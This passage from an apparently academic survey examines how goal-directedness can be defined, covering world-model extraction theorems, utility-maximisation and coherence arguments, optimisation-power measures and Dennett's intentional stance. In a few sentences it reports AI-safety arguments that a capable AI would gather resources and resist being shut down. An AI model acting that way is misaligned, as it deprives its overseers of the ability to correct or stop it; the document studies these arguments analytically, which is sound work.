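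The proof recovers the probabilities by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a repair robot has to bring one spare part to a broken pump that it can't inspect. The pump has either fault A, which only part A fixes, or fault B, which only part B fixes. Utility is 1 for a repair and 0 otherwise. Testers who want to know how likely fault A is in a pump exposed to frost can proceed as follows.

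1. They tell the robot that they have exposed the pump to frost. It brings part A, so fault A is at least as likely as fault B.
2. They then expose the pump to frost with probability *q*, and otherwise create fault B themselves. If *p* is the probability of fault A after frost, its overall probability is now *qp*.
3. They lower *q* until the robot switches to part B. An optimal robot switches when *qp* = 0.5. If this happens at *q* = 0.714, then *p* = 0.5/0.714 = 0.7.

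The testers can repeat this for pumps they have kept warm. If fault A has a probability of only 0.2 in those pumps, frost makes the fault more likely. This conclusion is causal, not just correlational, because the testers controlled the frost. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, and the estimate of *p* can be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74.

Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of this kind, an optimal agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the recovered probabilities have an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, they prove that an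 approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The agent has to handle interventions on every relevant variable, which is a severe requirement. A thermostat falls far short of it, because it fails when someone connects it to an air conditioner.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a companion result in *General agents contain world models* for agents that act repeatedly and pursue many goals. The environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, such as repairing a machine in a set series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its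 longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable.

The method again relies on either-or choices. Suppose a mouse on an icy square tries to step right and succeeds with probability 0.75. An observer asks it to try the step 100 times, returning after each attempt, and to use its first action to commit to one of two results: at most *r* successes, or more than *r*. As *r* increases, an optimal mouse switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" at *r* = 75, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.75. These goals have a depth of 201, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt.

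If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the icy step and a depth of 201, the bound is 0.046 if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, and 0.14 if it succeeds only 10% as often. The weaker agent would have to handle goals of depth 1,801 to reach the same bound as the stronger one. Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0033 even for the stronger agent. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned whether the event can happen at all. This significantly limits the use of an extracted model to check for unlikely accidents.

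The theorem holds only for goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be extracted from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step. Such an agent can pick the action most likely to work without representing the probability itself. In experiments with randomly generated environments of 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that completely failed at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

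The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that may choose at random, δ has to be below one half, because in the either-or tasks an agent that tosses a coin between the two results succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even if it knows nothing about the probabilities.

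Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations. But the theorem does not refute Brooks on explicit representations, because it shows only that someone who could query the policy enough times could reconstruct the environment's probabilities. Richens and colleagues say this does not show that the agent uses a model for planning. Levine makes a similar point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open how, or even whether, the model is represented inside the agent.

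The extracted model may also differ from what the agent believes. It matches the real environment because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds there. If the agent instead acts competently by the standards of a mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model.

### The agent-like structure problem

The *agent-like structure problem* is the question of whether goal-reaching behaviour implies that a system contains a world-model and a search process. In one version, the question is whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states contains both components with a probability that approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. The components have to be fairly separate parts of the system. The search process takes in a problem and returns a plan, and it can consult the world-model to do so.

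Robustness matters because many simple things have large effects. A script that exploits a software flaw could take over thousands of computers without any model or search of its own, but it would stop working once people fixed the flaw. A system that kept finding new flaws would be much more likely to contain a model or do search.

Theorems about behaviour cannot settle the problem because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In principle, a table that listed an action for every history and goal could act the same way as an agent that plans, and the extraction procedures would recover the same probabilities from both. Such a table would be impossibly large in practice. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*. A system of realistic size therefore has to compress the information, but not necessarily into a separate model and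 search process.

A planner could also mix modelling and planning. It might start with a rough plan, generate a few models of the world that fit its observations, adjust the plan to work better in those models, discard the models and repeat. With enough repetitions, it would arrive at the same plan as an agent that built one overall model and then searched for the best plan. But its memory would never contain a model representing everything it had learned. This method would generally need more computation, so a theorem might still show that the most efficient systems keep modelling and planning apart.

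In another example, a system also gains a model when it is made more efficient. Suppose a computer sends out robots every day to collect some resource, and each night copies the robots that collected the most, with small variations. The robots improve, but it is hard to identify a world-model or a search process in the system. To speed up the improvement, engineers then train a network to predict how much a robot with a given policy would collect, and have the computer search for policies that the network predicts will collect a lot. Both versions steer towards the same result, but only the faster one has a recognisable model and search.

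## Goal-directedness as maximising a utility function

In economics and decision theory, an agent is a system whose choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. As a definition of goal-directedness, this requires only that the function fit the system's choices. The system need not contain the function, a feedback loop, a stable state or an internal model. Supporters argue that a system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it values. Critics reply that any behaviour, even a rock's, fits some utility function.

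### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can summarise an agent's preferences. Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a flight and a 30% chance of no trip. It has four axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For all lotteries *X*, *Y* and *Z*:

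- *Completeness*: the agent finds *X* at least as good as *Y*, or *Y* at least as good as *X*, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if it finds *X* at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* at least as good as *Z*, it finds *X* at least as good as *Z*.
- *Independence*: if it prefers *X* to *Y*, then for any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* to *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z*.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then it prefers some mixture of *X* and *Z* to *Y*, and prefers *Y* to some other mixture of *X* and *Z*.

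An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first lottery's expected *u* is at least as high as the second's. Levine notes that *u* is unique except that one can replace it with *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any real *b*.

Suppose a travel-booking agent prefers a flight to the train, and the train to no trip. We can assign the flight a utility of 1 and no trip a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between the train and an 80% chance of the flight (with no trip otherwise), the train has a utility of 0.8. To maximise expected utility, the agent must then prefer the train to a 70% chance of the flight. It must also prefer a coin toss between the flight and the train, which has an expected utility of 0.9, to an 85% chance of the flight. Multiplying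 every utility by 100 would change none of these preferences, so the numbers represent only how the agent trades one outcome against another, not how strongly it wants any of them.

### Money pumps

The usual reason for expecting a capable machine to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can willingly accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Philosophers call such a series a *money pump*. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses an example in which an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent ends up where it started, with $150 less.

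Money-pump arguments give a reason for preferences to be consistent with one another, but not for having any particular preferences. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with pizza toppings. Someone who ranks mushroom, pineapple and onion consistently will not pay for a series of trades that returns them to the topping they started with, but there are at least six consistent rankings, and the argument does not favour any of them.

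Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers, because agents with circular preferences get poorer. Many writers on AI safety go further and argue that a very capable AI will not leave itself open to exploitation, so it will maximise expected utility. They conclude that it will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

A system can maximise expected utility without pursuing a goal. For example, a system that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all four axioms, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value represents its preferences, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. A goal-directed agent also doesn't have to satisfy the axioms. A collector who cannot rank a painting against a sculpture violates completeness, but may still spend years looking for both. The theorem is even weaker when there is no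 uncertainty, because the axioms about mixtures don't apply and only a consistent ranking of outcomes remains.

### The triviality argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pressed this objection in a series of posts in 2018, one of which is *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. His argument uses a construction that others had published before him:

1. A deterministic policy π prescribes one action after each possible history of observations and actions.
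2. Let *U* be 1 for a complete history if every action in it is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 for all other histories.
3. Whatever the environment does, a system that follows π produces a history worth 1.
4. No history is worth more than 1, so π maximises expected utility, whatever the system believes about its environment.

Every policy, including one that acts at random at each step, maximises a constant utility function. If the behaviour is fixed in advance, it also maximises a function that rewards exactly that behaviour. For example, a robot's builder might draw random numbers before switching it on, and these might make it twitch at steps 2, 3 and 7 out of ten. The robot then perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to histories with twitches at exactly those steps and 0 to the rest. Similarly, a rock perfectly maximises the function that rewards doing nothing.

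Nobody can write down *U* without already knowing what the robot will do, so *U* adds nothing to the list of twitches. By contrast, saying that a chess program wants checkmate helps an observer predict its reply to a position that neither has seen before. *U* also gives no reason to fear the robot. A machine with the goal of twitching as often as possible over the next century would have reason to get spare batteries and guard its off switch. This robot twitches three times and does nothing to stop someone from breaking it after the second twitch.

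Most of the replies accept the logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument "technically sound", but holds that a system worth modelling as a maximiser will seem goal-directed. That is plausible, and it explains why the robot does not seem goal-directed, since nobody would bother to model it as a maximiser. But it changes the test from whether a utility function fits the system's behaviour to whether the function is useful for modelling it, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no bearing on usefulness.

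Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the pressure towards coherence still pushes AI in that direction. Shah replied that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things in the world, but that assuming such an agent means assuming goal-directedness from the start.

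Another reply is that if developers score an AI on its results, one that pays to travel in circles will score badly, and training will remove the habit however well it fits some strange utility function. This seems the best of the replies. Levine likewise observes that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly in its reward. However, the reply's main premise is a fact about how companies build AI, which doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. Training on results also doesn't determine which goal the system ends up with. The maze network, for example, ran to the corner instead of the cheese.

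### Restricting the utility function

Whether a policy counts as optimal depends on which utility functions one allows, as in Kalman's inverse problem, so the natural fix is to allow fewer. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids the problem by measuring how well a given utility function predicts the policy.) But no such restriction excludes a rock, because it has only one available action and is therefore optimal under every utility function.

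One proposal is to define utility over states of the world at a single moment, instead of whole histories. The circular traveller then looks incoherent, because it paid $150 to return to a state it could have stayed in. The robot no longer counts as a utility maximiser either, as long as its twitches leave no trace and the function doesn't assign every state the same utility.

But many ordinary goals concern histories. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment that contains enough information to show whether the author succeeded, since records can be lost or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. The restriction also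 excludes people who care about keeping promises, rather than about being in a world where promises have been kept.

The definition also becomes trivial again if states are described in enough detail. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking the traveller is in a new state and may prefer it to the old one. If a state includes a full log of past actions, a utility function over states can represent any preferences that a utility function over histories can. Restricting utility functions to states therefore works only if the description of a state leaves out whatever people consider unimportant, and the axioms do not specify what to leave out.

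Another option is to require the utility function to be simple. If coin tosses determine whether a robot twitches at each of 1,000 steps, the function that rewards its exact behaviour takes about 1,000 bits to write down, so a limit of 500 bits would exclude it. But the limit would still allow functions that reward doing nothing or, in one of Shah's examples, always picking the action whose name begins with the letter A, because both take very few bits. It would also exclude goals that are complicated but real, such as human well-being, which Shah thinks should count and which nobody has managed to write down briefly.

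Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, limit the reward functions in another way. They favour *sparse* ones, which give almost no reward except in a few states, because earning such rewards usually takes foresight. They consider three ways of drawing a policy:

- choosing one completely at random;
- drawing a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it;
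- doing the same with a random sparse reward function.

A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that one method produces it divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method does. If a policy is equally likely in advance to have come from either method, and a classifier assigns a probability of 0.75 to the more goal-directed one, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

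Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small random environments with 10 states and 4 actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that left the system where it was, which the optimised policies did less often. This is a sensible clue in general, but a machine that holds its position wherever someone puts it would get a low score. They also fine-tuned three versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using the error on one token (a word or word fragment) per text, on ten tokens, or on all of them. A classifier given the models' internal activations could put the three versions in order. This is evidence that the classifier detects how sparse the training signal was, but only weak evidence that it detects goals.

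A third restriction requires utility to rise with money, energy or some other resource. Money pumps already rely on a similar assumption, since the $150 matters only if the traveller values money, or something that money stands for, more than the ride. The requirement excludes the circular traveller and any robot that runs down its battery by twitching. But it also excludes a philanthropist who wants to die with nothing, and a program meant to delete itself and free its memory for others. The requirement also makes the argument circular for the purposes of AI safety. The worry is that agents with many different goals will seek resources as a means, so a definition that makes resources the goal assumes the conclusion. Shah treats the pursuit of power as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour, not its defining characteristic.

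The most promising restriction is to require competence across many environments. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a large table. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly while the other plays terribly, so only the searching program seems to be trying to win.

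Requiring competence excludes the table, but this alone does not exclude the twitching robot, which by step 3 of the triviality argument earns the maximum of its own peculiar utility function in every environment. The requirement also needs a limit on which goals count, and Shah says he does not know how to draw that line in theory. Requiring competence also counts against specialised agents. A chess engine with its rules built in cannot play reversed chess, and a frog that can catch only moving flies would starve among dead ones, yet both pursue something in the settings they are suited to. An agent with false beliefs about a new environment may also fail there, even though its goal has not changed.

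### The dispute over coherence theorems

The triviality argument grants that capable agents will maximise expected utility and denies that much follows. Thornley attacks the earlier step. Arbital speaks of a "large family of coherence theorems" behind expected utility. By a coherence theorem, Thornley means one which states that an agent is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, none of the results that people cite has this content:

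- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, like similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, links axioms to a utility function without mentioning dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They constrain beliefs, not preferences.
- Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief.
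- The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes from the outset that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. An agent can fail to prefer either of two options without being indifferent between them, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Completeness therefore doesn't follow from the fact that an agent that has to choose will choose something, though people often think it does. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot will make them choose it, but adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may bring someone no closer to choosing between the egg and a long-lost wedding album. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised this possibility, and Karni and Vierø, in a paper on incomplete preferences, quote their remark that allowing for such cases "may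 even in a way be more realistic".

Thornley credits a money pump for completeness to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent can have the egg, or give it up and then choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, it may give up the egg. Since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, it may then take the egg minus a dollar, losing a dollar for nothing.

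Thornley points out that the agent's preferences permit this result but do not force it. The agent can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg keeps the album. Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what choices are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences.

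1. Suppose the agent turned down *A* and now faces *B* and *C*. The rule forbids *B* because the agent prefers *A* to *B*.
2. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it also preferred *B* to *C*.
3. By transitivity, it would then prefer *A* to *C* as well, so both remaining options would be worse than *A*.
4. An agent that planned ahead would have seen this and taken *A*. The conflict therefore never arises.

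The damage spreads to the other axioms, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

One critic, discussing *There are no coherence theorems*, called the title "straightforwardly wrong". The critic argued that the cited theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence, that completeness seems reasonable, and that Thornley had not described a realistic case of a highly intelligent and economically useful system without it. The complaint about the title is mostly about wording, since Thornley was using a definition taken from earlier writers and accepts that the theorems are relevant to coherence. The request for an example is a stronger objection, because his proof shows that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation, but not that training would produce such an agent or that the agent would keep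 its gaps.

Thornley's claim that no utility function represents such an agent is compatible with Shah's claim that some utility function fits any behaviour, because Thornley is describing the agent's preferences over lotteries and Shah is describing its actions. Those preferences include the fact that an extra dollar doesn't decide the agent's choice between the egg and the album. An agent that follows Thornley's rule will refuse the egg minus a dollar if it previously gave up the egg, but might accept it if it started with the album. Its actions therefore depend on the past, and a utility function over histories can fit them.

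In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, though he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

This dispute matters less for goal-directedness than its participants' tone suggests. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album can still prefer more money to less, plan for years to get it and object to being switched off, so incomplete preferences do not make it harmless.

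### Optimization power and Kosoy's measure of agency

Two measures from this tradition replace the yes-or-no question of whether a utility function fits with a number. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a ranking of outcomes and asks how small a target the system hit:

optimization power = log₂(1 / the share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the result is 10 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best outcome of eight, which scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others, or there are infinitely many, the measure uses the probability of doing at least as well by default instead of this share.

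The measure takes the ranking and the default as given. The twitching robot shows why the ranking matters. Over ten steps, it can twitch or stay still in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so if its actual pattern ranks above all the others, it has 10 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem, using the example of a coin that produces a random-looking string of heads and tails. He argued that describing something as an optimizer is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of events. Specifying the robot's top-ranked pattern takes 10 bits and saves 10, so calling the robot an optimizer doesn't shorten the description.

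The default is no easier to justify. One commentator on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that picking up a bottle of water is trivial when it is within reach and very hard when one must first make the bottle. A default that ignored the circumstances would give both tasks the same score, so choosing the right default amounts to deciding how hard each task is, which is most of what the measure was meant to determine. The score also ignores effort, since a system that succeeds on its millionth attempt gets as many bits as one that succeeds on its first. And because the score uses only a ranking of outcomes, the second-best of three earns 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Using utilities would fix this, but they have no natural scale, so multiplying them all by ten would have to leave the measure unchanged.

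A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, proposed a measure that does not need to be told the goal. The idea is that an agent does something complicated for a simple reason. In outline, one considers every pair of a utility function *U* and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment, and finds the pair that maximises

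A system's goal-directedness with respect to a utility function *U* and ζ can be measured as the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system, by *U* and ζ, minus the length of the shortest description of *U* and ζ.

Suppose the rules of chess, the aim of winning and some beliefs about opponents take 5,000 bits to specify, and no program shorter than a million bits plays as well as a certain engine. The engine then scores at least 995,000. The rock scores about zero because a tiny program can reproduce its behaviour. The robot with 1,000 coin-tossed steps also scores about zero, because its utility function takes as many bits to specify as its policy. Xu and Rivera describe their measure as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's.

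Kosoy's measure assumes a programming language, a boundary between the system and its environment, and a limit on computation. The limit is essential because without it, a short program could read *U* and ζ, try every plan and carry out the best one. This program would do at least as well as any system and be hardly longer than the description of *U* and ζ, so no system could score much above zero.

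Even with the limit, the measure gives odd results for easy goals. A thermostat scores about zero because a short program can switch a heater on and off. A far more sophisticated machine would also score about zero if it devoted itself entirely to a goal that a short program could achieve just as well.

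## Goals as the better explanation: agents and devices

Any behaviour fits some utility function, but most such functions are useless for predicting what a system will do next. Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on this difference between fitting behaviour and predicting it. In his view, a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of what it does.

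### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting a system:

- The *physical stance* uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The *design stance* assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium.
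- The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do what furthers those wants. A chess computer will not take a knight if it "knows" that doing so would cost it a rook.

Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs is to assume that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

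The intentional stance works for a surprisingly wide range of things. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. We could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we can predict that just as well from the physical stance. For Dennett, attributing goals is justified when it lets us make predictions that we could not make from the other stances, or could not make in practice.

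This seems to make goals depend on the observer, since a Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would never need goals to predict behavior. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss a real pattern. Suppose someone phones to say they are driving home for dinner. A human listener predicts the arrival immediately, while the Martian has to trace every turn of the car. A closed road would change the route but probably not the destination, so the human's correct prediction would amaze the Martian. Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", in a passage reproduced on the web page *The intentional stance*. Observers can choose whether to look for the patterns, but that choice doesn't affect whether the predictions succeed. However, Dennett offers no measure of how much better one stance predicts than another.

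### Comparing two families of descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, and considers two kinds of description.

A *device* is a rule that maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. The device mixture, *M*_d, is the average probability of the recorded outputs under the rules being considered, weighted by each rule's prior probability.

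An *agent* consists of a utility function, a model of the environment and an error rate ε. It takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. The agent mixture, *M*_g, averages over utility functions and all values of ε.

If the observer starts with no preference between the two families, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | outputs) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

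Orseau and colleagues report each mixture's *negative log-likelihood*, −ln *M*. A lower value means a better fit, and a mixture whose value is lower by *d* is favored by odds of e^*d* to 1.

The result depends on which devices the observer considers. The most general choice is every computable rule, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a rule whose program takes ℓ bits. This *universal prior* makes agents and devices harder to tell apart, because a short interpreter program can take any utility function and work out the best action. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, an agent with an ℓ-bit goal is also a device of about ℓ + *c* bits. The agent family's advantage can therefore never exceed about *c* bits, however long the system pursues its goal, and *c* depends on the programming language.

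A *speed prior* also penalises computing time. A device that runs the interpreter is then penalised for the time it spends planning, whereas an agent description is not penalised for finding the best action. This restores the contrast between devices and agents but may make everything look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving an ℓ-bit goal a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The factor of two in the exponent is only an example, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

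### The gridworld experiment

For their experiment, Orseau and colleagues used simpler families of devices and agents. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts. An agent has access to the whole map and aims to reach one of the balloons.

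| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |
| Switching goals, with switching modelled | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
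| Switching goals, with switching not modelled | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

The device mixture starts with all four moves equally likely in every context, then learns the system's habits. If a context leads to the same move *n* times, those moves add ln[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6] to the score. A loop of four cells takes four habits, such as "after moving up, move right". Using each habit six times adds 4 × ln 84 ≈ 17.7, close to the reported 18.0. No balloon explains the loop, so the agent mixture scores 37.5, worse than the 34.7 from pure guessing over 25 moves.

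An agent description does well when one goal explains many moves. If a system makes 20 moves in a row that are each the only best move, the score is at most ln 21 for learning that errors are rare plus ln 4 for identifying the balloon, or about 4.4. A device has to learn separate habits for different directions, and each turn in open space breaks a habit it has just learned. On the straight path, the agent description leads by 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1. But this lead also depends on giving the agent a map, while the device is given only one cell.

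Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", explains the wall-following path without supposing that the triangle wants to avoid walls. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals on their list, so the experiment never compared it with the rule. Adding it as a fifth goal would raise the score of any path towards a balloon by only ln 5 − ln 4 ≈ 0.2. If the best moves for avoiding walls happened to match the path along them, this addition could have reversed the result. Allowing every possible goal would bring back the triviality problem, which the short list prevents here and which a preference for simple goals would otherwise have to prevent.

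When the moves are random, the scores imply a 92% probability that the system is a device, but this only means that the device mixture describes the moves better than the agent mixture does. Giving each move a probability of one quarter would score 138.6 and beat both.

In the last case, the triangle heads towards one balloon but turns towards another before it arrives. With the switching model, which lets the goal change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), the path is clearly classified as an agent's. Without this model, the same path is clearly classified as a device's, so an observer who assumes that agents never change goals will misclassify those that do.

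### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine's states

Another approach starts from the inside of the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with internal states, inputs that change the state, and an output that depends on the state. An observer imagines a partially observable MDP and assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the MDP's hidden states. The interpretation is *consistent* if:

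- whenever the machine receives an input, the belief assigned to its new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief and taking account of the action and the input;
- in every state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

The example uses a decision problem with two hidden states, A and B, that the operations researcher Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of A. The machine outputs action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, as Sondik's solution requires.

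1. Suppose *m* is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. In the imagined problem, this action leads to A with probability 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so the probability of A is now 0.45.
2. The machine receives input 2, which has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.6 in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.33) = 0.12.
3. The machine's own update rule in this case is *m*′ = −1/5 − 12/(5*m* − 40), which also gives 0.12. This is still above the threshold, so the machine takes action 2 again.
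4. If it receives input 2 once more, both calculations give about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1.

Nothing in the machine's real surroundings has to correspond to A or B. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so the definition allows an agent to be wrong about the world. The 2025 regulator theorem uses a similar interpretation, with sets of possible states instead of probabilities. But the observer must know how the machine works inside, and the updates must follow Bayes' rule exactly, which excludes any machine that only approximates it.

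Consistency is also too easy to achieve. For any deterministic machine, an observer can imagine a world that is a copy of the machine, changes in the same way with each input, and gives a reward only when the machine produces its usual output. The observer can then always interpret the machine's state as a correct belief about the state of this world, and its output as an optimal action.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) meet the same obstacle in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which considers only a system's behaviour. They combine beliefs and goal in a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that also produces a success signal the system cannot observe. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

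One theorem states that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. The proof for deterministic policies resembles the triviality argument, using a goal that fails if the system departs from the policy. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. McGregor and colleagues point out that this is a challenge for Orseau and colleagues, since no special kind of behaviour distinguishes agents. A Bayesian comparison can meet the challenge only by using priors that give little weight to such contrived goals. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and so leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

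McGregor and colleagues also find that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system can depend on the goal attributed to it. Suppose a stranded sailor fires a flare that a passing ship will see nine times in ten, and the sailor cannot tell whether the ship saw it. What the sailor does next matters only if nobody saw the flare, so the sailor should act as if it had failed. They prove that an observer may always update an optimal system's beliefs in this way, using Bayes' rule but also assuming that the system has not yet succeeded. The observer would then attribute to the sailor the belief that the flare had failed, although the sailor may think it probably worked.

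### The thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network

Dennett says a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. A small calculation in the style of Orseau and colleagues shows how close the agent and device explanations are in this case. Suppose an observer records 100 correct decisions by the thermostat, 50 in a cold room and 50 in a warm one.

- A device with one rule for a cold room and one for a warm room scores 2 × ln 51 ≈ 7.9.
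- An agent scores ln 101 ≈ 4.6 for always making the best decision, plus ln *N* for picking out the right set point from *N* candidates.

The two scores are equal when *N* is about 26, so the thermostat is probably an agent with ten candidate set points and probably a device with a hundred, even though its behaviour is the same. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes checking whether a single mechanism covers all the behaviour that the goal is meant to explain. This test does not depend on the number of candidates. A single mechanism covers all of a simple thermostat's behaviour, so talk of goals adds little.

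AlphaGo's policy network is a harder case. AlphaGo is a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game go, and its policy network is a neural network that proposes moves directly from the board position. Orseau and colleagues note that the network plays well even without AlphaGo's search through possible continuations. Although the network is entirely reactive, a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. By their standard, this difference strongly favors taking the intentional stance toward the network.

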